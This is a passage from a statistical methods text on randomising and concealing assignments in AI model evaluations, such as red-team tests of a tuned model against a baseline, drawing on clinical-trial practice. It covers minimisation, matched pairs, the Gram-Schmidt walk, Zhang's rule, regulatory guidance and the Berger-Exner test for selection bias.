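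Hiding the running counts, the rule and the log of past assignments makes guessing harder but does not always prevent it. Zhang proves that under Pocock and Simon's rule, even a guesser with partial information keeps an advantage in large trials, provided the guesses tend in the right direction. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also advise keeping the people who generate and conceal the assignments completely separate from those who enrol participants. In an AI company, the engineers who write the assignment program should therefore not write attacks. Someone outside the testing team still has to watch the counts, because mistakes in the program are a known risk. *Use of randomisation in clinical trials* reports that British trialists named programming difficulties and errors as the most common problem with minimisation.

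Minimisation can include a random element, so that each assignment follows the preferred group only with probability *p*. Even someone who knows everything except the random draws then cannot guess more than a proportion *p* of assignments correctly in the long run. The random element also makes the groups slightly less balanced.

Leaving tester identity out of the rule makes it harder for testers to predict assignments from their own logs. With 12 testers and ten conversations each, about one tester in nine would then have a split of 8–2 or worse between the models, but the analysis can adjust for the tester. If testers differ greatly in skill, the developer may prefer to keep identity as a factor and rely on the random element to make assignments hard to predict, as Brown and colleagues recommended for hospitals.

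Blinding the raters takes little effort and reduces biased scoring, though it does not prevent selection bias. In medical trials, biased scoring distorted subjective outcomes more than poor allocation concealment did.

The British trialists reported some less convincing tactics. Some assigned the first 20 or so patients by simple randomisation or blocks before starting minimisation, which does little to make later assignments less predictable. Others added irrelevant factors as noise. This may confuse someone who does not know the factors, but it makes prediction easier for someone who does, and it loosens the balance on the factors that matter. Others alternated between minimisation and simple randomisation. Choosing between the two by coin toss each time is the same as setting *p* to 0.75.

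### Assigning all the units at once

Batch assignment suits units that are all known at the start but can each go to only one model, such as testers who will spend weeks with one model or secret prompts that the owner will submit only once. It usually works better than minimisation for these units because it can compare them all before placing any, while minimisation has to place each one without knowing what will come later.

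The simplest batch method is to form *matched pairs* and split each with a coin:

1. Score every unit on something that predicts the outcome, such as the estimated chance that an attack will break the baseline.
2. Sort the units by score and pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on.
3. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which member goes to the tuned model. The other goes to the baseline.
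4. Compare the models within pairs in the analysis.

Suppose 400 secret prompts have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the developer shuffles them into two equal arms, the arms' average scores typically differ by 0.029. Minimisation on five bands of the score would reduce the typical difference to about 0.006, and matched pairs would reduce it to about 0.00025.

Pairing is harder with many factors. If the 400 prompts fall at random into the 1,200 strata of the earlier example, only about 54 of the 200 pairs can match on every factor, so the rest must match on fewer factors or on a combined score. A tester who drops out also leaves their partner without a match.

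*Re-randomisation* means shuffling the units until the arms are similar enough. (The re-randomisation test described earlier is something else, a way of analysing the results.) The steps are:

1. Choose a measure of imbalance and a threshold before drawing any assignment.
2. Shuffle the units into two equal arms.
3. Keep the assignment if its imbalance is below the threshold. Otherwise discard it and shuffle again.
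4. When testing for significance, replay the whole procedure, including the discarding.

The usual measure of imbalance is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which combines the differences between the arms' averages, allowing for how much the factors vary and how they correlate. As Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues (2019) explain in *Balancing covariates in randomized experiments with the Gram–Schmidt Walk design*, the method's weakness is that the number of shuffles needed for a given improvement grows exponentially with the number of factors. If the differences in averages are roughly normal, halving the typical imbalance on two numerical factors takes two or three shuffles, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 50. With 20 factors, those numbers rise to about 1,400 and more than 10¹⁶.

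Harshaw and colleagues propose the *Gram–Schmidt walk* for such cases. It gives each unit a number between −1 (the baseline) and +1 (the tuned model). Every unit starts at 0, which means it is not yet assigned to either.

1. Pick one undecided unit at random as the pivot.
2. Calculate how the other undecided units should move so that they cancel, as far as possible, the imbalance that moving the pivot would cause.
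3. Move them all together, forwards or backwards, until at least one unit reaches −1 or +1. A weighted coin chooses the direction. The shorter move is more likely, by just enough to leave every unit's expected position unchanged.
4. Assign the units that have reached −1 or +1. If the pivot is among them, pick a new pivot. Continue until every unit has an arm.

Since the expected position stays at 0 throughout, each unit has an even chance of getting either model.

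A parameter φ, between 0 and 1, sets how much randomness the walk keeps. Suppose there are only two testers, equally skilled. At φ = 0 they always get different models, as in a matched-pair design. At φ = 1 an independent coin toss decides each tester's model. At φ = 0.5 they get different models three times in four.

Balancing on factors that turn out not to matter can make the estimate less accurate, so some randomness is worth keeping. In the worst case, the mean squared error is at most 1/φ times what full randomisation would give, so a developer who sets φ to 0.5 risks at most doubling it. When φ favours balance, the squared imbalance is smaller than under full randomisation by a factor of roughly the number of units divided by the number of factors. With 400 prompts and 20 factors, that factor is 20, so the typical imbalance is about 4.5 times smaller. If the factors are the several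 hundred numbers in an embedding, the gain almost vanishes. Harshaw and colleagues provide confidence intervals that are valid in small samples, but warn that these can be far too wide when φ strongly favours balance.

An assignment chosen without randomness to best balance the recorded factors may still balance other factors poorly. The statistician who wrote as "Student", however, argued in 1938 that chance can only make the groups less alike. Harshaw and colleagues cite a model by Banerjee and colleagues in which an experimenter who only has to satisfy their own beliefs picks one assignment outright, while an experimenter who has to convince a sceptical audience randomises. A company that tests its own model usually has to convince such an audience.

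Matched pairs are enough for most developers who have one good risk score. The walk is more useful when there are several factors and no reliable way to combine them.

### A trial that assigned 153 novices at once

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which the research organisation Active Site ran in 2025, is an example of batch assignment in an AI study. After recruiting all 153 novices, the researchers used simple randomisation separately for people who preferred the morning session and those who preferred the afternoon. They stratified by session only to ensure there was enough laboratory space, since the two arms worked in separate rooms. The final split of 77 to 76 was partly luck, because simple randomisation of 153 people produces a split that even only about one time in eight.

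The random numbers came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's public Randomness Beacon, which publishes new ones at regular intervals. The researchers registered in advance the publication times of the numbers they would use. This prevented them from running the assignment program repeatedly and keeping the result they liked best, and it lets an auditor reproduce the assignment.

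A developer could do the same at almost no cost, and it would address an obvious suspicion about a company's test of its own product. But once the beacon publishes its number, anyone with the program and the list of units can calculate the assignments, so the list must be final before the chosen time. If conversations arrive one by one, the server needs a new number after each entry.

Only two members of the study staff knew which arm each participant was in. Both were coordinators who collected the samples and took no part in the assessment or analysis.

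Balancing on biology experience would probably have added little precision. The trial admitted only people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory practice, and 84% of them scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience. If the other 16% had been 20 percentage points more likely to succeed at growing cells, the task on which the arms differed most, chance imbalance in experience would typically have shifted the comparison by 1.2 points. The comparison's standard error was about 7.8 points, so perfect balance on experience would have lowered its variance by about 2%.

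The trial's own data suggest an even smaller gain. Among participants without language models, only nonverbal reasoning predicted success at cell culture, and biology experience did not. Nonverbal reasoning would have been the better factor to balance, though the researchers could hardly have known this beforehand. They also gave the baseline surveys in the fifth session, after assignment, so they would have had to collect the information earlier. The trial's main difficulty, which no method of assignment can make up for, was that only nine people completed the full sequence of tasks, four with language models and five without.

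### Zhang's rule for units that arrive one at a time

When testers write their prompts throughout the study, the developer needs a sequential rule. Another of Zhang's designs responds to the size of the imbalance, like the gradual rule described earlier, and its response weakens as the experiment grows. This is meant to keep the groups balanced while making guesses about the next assignment nearly useless in the long run.

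Let *L* be the tuned model's average lead over the baseline at the new session's factor levels. In the version that Zhang simulated, session number *n* goes to the tuned model with probability

½ − 2*L*/(*n* − 1)^γ,

except that the probability never goes below 0.1 or above 0.9. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the rule relaxes.

In the earlier example, the tuned model led by 2, 1 and 2 at the three levels of the 25th session, so *L* is 5/3. With γ = 0.5, the session would go to the baseline with probability 0.9. If the same leads occurred at the 401st session, the probability would be 0.67. For the English fraud session with a new tester, where *L* is 1/3, the corresponding probabilities would be 0.64 and 0.53.

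Zhang proves that the typical imbalance at each factor level grows no faster than *n*^(γ/2), while a guesser's advantage over chance shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^(γ/2). A larger γ therefore gives less balance and less predictability. Zhang suggests γ = 0.5 as a compromise. Making the experiment 16 times as large then at most roughly doubles the typical imbalance.

Zhang's simulations used three factors and a guesser who knew everything. The correct-guess rates were:

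| Rule | 50 units | 100 units | 200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Minimisation, *p* = 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Minimisation, *p* = 2/3 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Zhang's rule, γ = 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Zhang's rule, γ = 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Zhang's rule is much harder to predict than minimisation with *p* = 0.9, but a developer can get most of the benefit by lowering *p*. With 50 units, minimisation with *p* = 2/3 is as hard to predict as Zhang's rule with γ = 0.8, and harder to predict than Zhang's rule with γ = 0.5. Zhang's rule becomes harder to predict than minimisation with *p* = 2/3 only in larger experiments. In the earlier example of a tester who sends hard prompts to the baseline and easy ones to the tuned model, the rates for 100 units would produce a false difference of 13 percentage points with *p* = 0.9, 6 with *p* = 2/3 and 5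 with Zhang's rule at γ = 0.8.

The choice of rule barely affected power. With 200 units and an analysis that adjusted for the factors, all five rules had between 69% and 70% power to detect the same moderate effect. With 50 units, the coin toss had 64% and the others had 66% or 67%. A developer worried about predictable assignment can therefore toss a coin for every unit and lose very little power, provided the analysis adjusts for the factors.

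### What regulators and guidelines advise

Drug regulators mainly object to minimisation without a random element. According to *Choosing and evaluating randomisation methods in clinical trials*, the regulators' shared statistical guideline, ICH E9 (International Conference on Harmonisation, 1998), advises against deterministic methods of this kind but allows them if they include an appropriate random element. The guideline also states that more than two or three stratification factors are rarely necessary.

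*Use of randomisation in clinical trials* reports that European regulators went further in 2003, describing such methods as highly controversial even with a random element and strongly advising against them. The US Food and Drug Administration did not regard minimisation as random and recommended adding a random element. European opposition seems to have softened since. In a 2022 focus group, one British statistician spoke of the European agency's hostility as something from fifteen years earlier.

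SPIRIT 2025, the guideline for trial protocols by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, is more lenient. It calls a random component "generally preferable", but adds that trialists usually consider minimised trials methodologically similar to randomised ones even when minimisation has no random component.

SPIRIT also recommends naming the factors and their cut-off points in the protocol, which is published before the trial. It recommends keeping other details of the rule, such as *p*, in a separate document that the people who enrol participants cannot see.

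Secrecy serves no purpose after the trial. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a checklist for reporting results, recommends reporting who generated the assignments, how they did it, any restrictions they used, such as stratification and block size, and how the sequence was concealed. An AI developer could follow both guidelines by giving the restricted document to an outside party before testing starts and publishing it with the results.

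Trialists have often not followed this advice. The British survey collected answers from 103 trialists in 2003 and 15 in 2011, and 67 of the 118 had used minimisation. Seventeen always used *p* = 1, and only one always kept a random element. Of those who gave values, 22 had used a *p* between 0.75 and 0.95 and seven had used a lower value. Half of those approached in 2003 replied, but only 11% did in 2011, so the results reflect the earlier period more than the later one.

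Trialists now seem to care more about predictability than balance. In the 2022 focus groups, 25 trialists from 20 British units discussed how they choose a method. Seven ranked unpredictability above balance and only one ranked balance first, though most stated no preference. Some said they can correct for imbalance in the analysis but not for selection bias. Many did not measure predictability in their own trials because they found it too difficult.

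Recent trials use random elements, but their reports can leave the size unclear. Bell, Sergenson and colleagues (2025), in *Spirometry to manage asthma in children*, describe minimisation on treatment centre, age, sex and asthma severity with "a random element (20%)". This could mean that 20% of assignments go to the group that gives worse balance, so *p* is 0.8, or that a coin toss decides 20% of assignments, so *p* is 0.9. The implant trial by Tortolano and colleagues also had a random element, but the paper does not give its size.

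### What an AI evaluation should report

Readers of an AI evaluation need enough detail to judge whether testers could have predicted the assignments and acted on their predictions. The report should give:

- the factors and their levels, and who or what labelled the units;
- the value of *p* itself, or the full formula if the developer used another rule;
- who could see past assignments, running counts or the rule, including engineers and automated testers with access to the files;
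- when each unit became final, relative to its assignment, and what happened to any that testers later abandoned;
- the result of a statistical check for selection.

The *Berger–Exner test*, published in 1999, is one such check. It is a formal test of the comparison that Berger and Christophi recommend plotting. Within each arm, the developer regresses the outcome on the recorded probability that each unit had, just before assignment, of going to the tuned model. If nobody selected prompts based on the expected arm, this probability should not predict the outcome.

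In *Accuracy of the Berger-Exner test for detecting third-order selection bias* (2014), Mickenautsch, Fu and colleagues, including Berger, simulated 1,575 trials with selection bias and 1,575 without. The test detected bias in all but one of the biased trials. When a *p*-value below 0.01 in either arm counted as a detection, the test raised a false alarm in 6% of the unbiased trials. At a threshold of 0.05, it did so in 18%, compared with the roughly 10% expected from two independent tests, so the stricter threshold is safer.

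The detection rate was near-perfect because the simulated selection was extreme. The investigator placed every patient who was bound to do well where the favoured treatment was most likely to be assigned, which exaggerated its effect by 71% to 99%. Mickenautsch and colleagues simulated only block randomisation and a method that caps the difference in arm sizes, not minimisation.

Under minimisation with *p* = 0.8, the recorded probability can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, so the test mostly compares units that followed the rule's preference with units that went against it. In the developer's 120 conversations, about 42 of the baseline's 60 would have followed the preference and 10 would have gone against it. If every tester knew the preference and chose between hard and easy prompts as in the earlier example, a test of the baseline's conversations at the 0.05 level would detect this only about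 40% of the time, or about 88% of the time with 400 conversations. In a small study, then, a test that finds no selection is weak evidence that no selection occurred. The test is even weaker at *p* = 1, because no unit goes against the preference and those that followed it can be compared only with ties.

Berger wants such audits to be routine in medicine, rather than a response to suspicion. But according to *The I2 Test for Selection Bias Risk Assessment in Single Trials*, the test needs data on individual patients, which trial reports seldom include. Prompts raise fewer privacy problems than patient data, so AI developers can publish each unit's factors, assignment probability, arm and outcome, and leave out the text of any jailbreak too dangerous to release.
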